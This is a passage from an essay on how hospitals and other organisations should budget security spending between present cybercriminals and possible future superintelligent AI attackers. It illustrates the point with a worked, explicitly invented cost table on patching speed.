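Switching to memory-safe languages also helps in both cases, but it can temporarily take time away from present needs. A supplier with two programmers might need a year to rewrite its records software, and during that year it would fix fewer of the flaws that customers report. The rewrite is easier to justify if the supplier expects stronger attackers to keep finding similar flaws in the old code.

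Restricting access to an advanced model takes nothing directly from a hospital's budget, since the developer does most of the work. But it puts defenders who can't get the model at a disadvantage, such as a small supplier outside the approved programmes, and takes up the time of officials who could be working on fraud. The restriction can still help with ordinary security if defenders use the delay to patch their systems.

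The objection is most convincing for the last row of the table. If the water company pays experts to design protection against a kind of attack that nobody has seen, it can't spend that money on replacing the passwords criminals are stealing now. It would also have little way of knowing whether the design worked. A government can afford some of this research for all water companies, but a single company usually should not pay for it until it has basic protections in place.

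### Whether anyone needs to mention superintelligence

Many measures help against both present attacks and a future superintelligence, so critics can say that discussing superintelligence adds nothing. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that work on present concerns also reduces longer-term dangers, and that AI is more likely to cause mass deaths if it is flawed and not very intelligent. On this view, a hospital should buy login keys because criminals steal passwords, and its board doesn't need to consider superintelligence.

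In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan agree that fixing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction, but they take this as a reason to discuss both the current problems and the risk of extinction. Price also wants one community to work on short-term and long-term risks, partly because decisions made now can limit what people can do later.

Price adds a rule, "big bang, low bar", under which the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Taking commercial aviation as a guide, he suggests one in ten million as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. The rule is a good answer to anyone who wants to drop the subject entirely, but it is much less help in setting a budget, because many dangers exceed so low a limit and the rule does not rank them. A hospital also has to know how much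 harm its next $100,000 would prevent, which may be very little for an enormous danger that nobody knows how to reduce.

The better reply to the critics is that considering long-range risks changes how much to buy of a measure that protects against both present and future threats, and how soon to buy it. Suppose a hospital takes 43 days to patch its systems. It can keep that pace, pay $200,000 a year to patch in ten days, or pay $600,000 a year to patch in one. The losses below are invented for illustration.

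| Patch time | Yearly cost | Losses to today's attackers | Extra losses if much stronger AI attackers exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | $0 | $1.0 million | $1.5 million |
| 10 days | $200,000 | $700,000 | $1.2 million |
| 1 day | $600,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 |

If the hospital considers only today's attackers, ten-day patching is the best choice. Cost and losses total $900,000, compared with $1 million for 43 days and $1.2 million for one day. If much stronger attackers are certain to exist that year, one-day patching is clearly best, at $1.5 million compared with $2.1 million for ten days. One-day patching becomes the better choice once the chance of such attackers exceeds one in three. Two people who agree that patching helps against all attackers could therefore still disagree about whether to spend $200,000 or $600,000 on it, and they would have to discuss future AI to settle the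 disagreement.

The prospect of much stronger attackers can also affect when a hospital buys something. Present crime might justify replacing an old scanner when it wears out, while the future threat might justify replacing it five years early. The critics are right that present crime is reason enough to buy login keys. But the hospital needs the argument about future attackers to justify choosing a more expensive measure or buying one earlier, and those are the purchases that take money from something else.

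Justifying the basics by present crime alone also has a practical advantage. A board that bought login keys because it had heard that superintelligence would arrive in 2028 might cancel the next order in 2029 if nothing had happened. The board would still have a reason to order more if it had bought them because criminals try stolen passwords every week.
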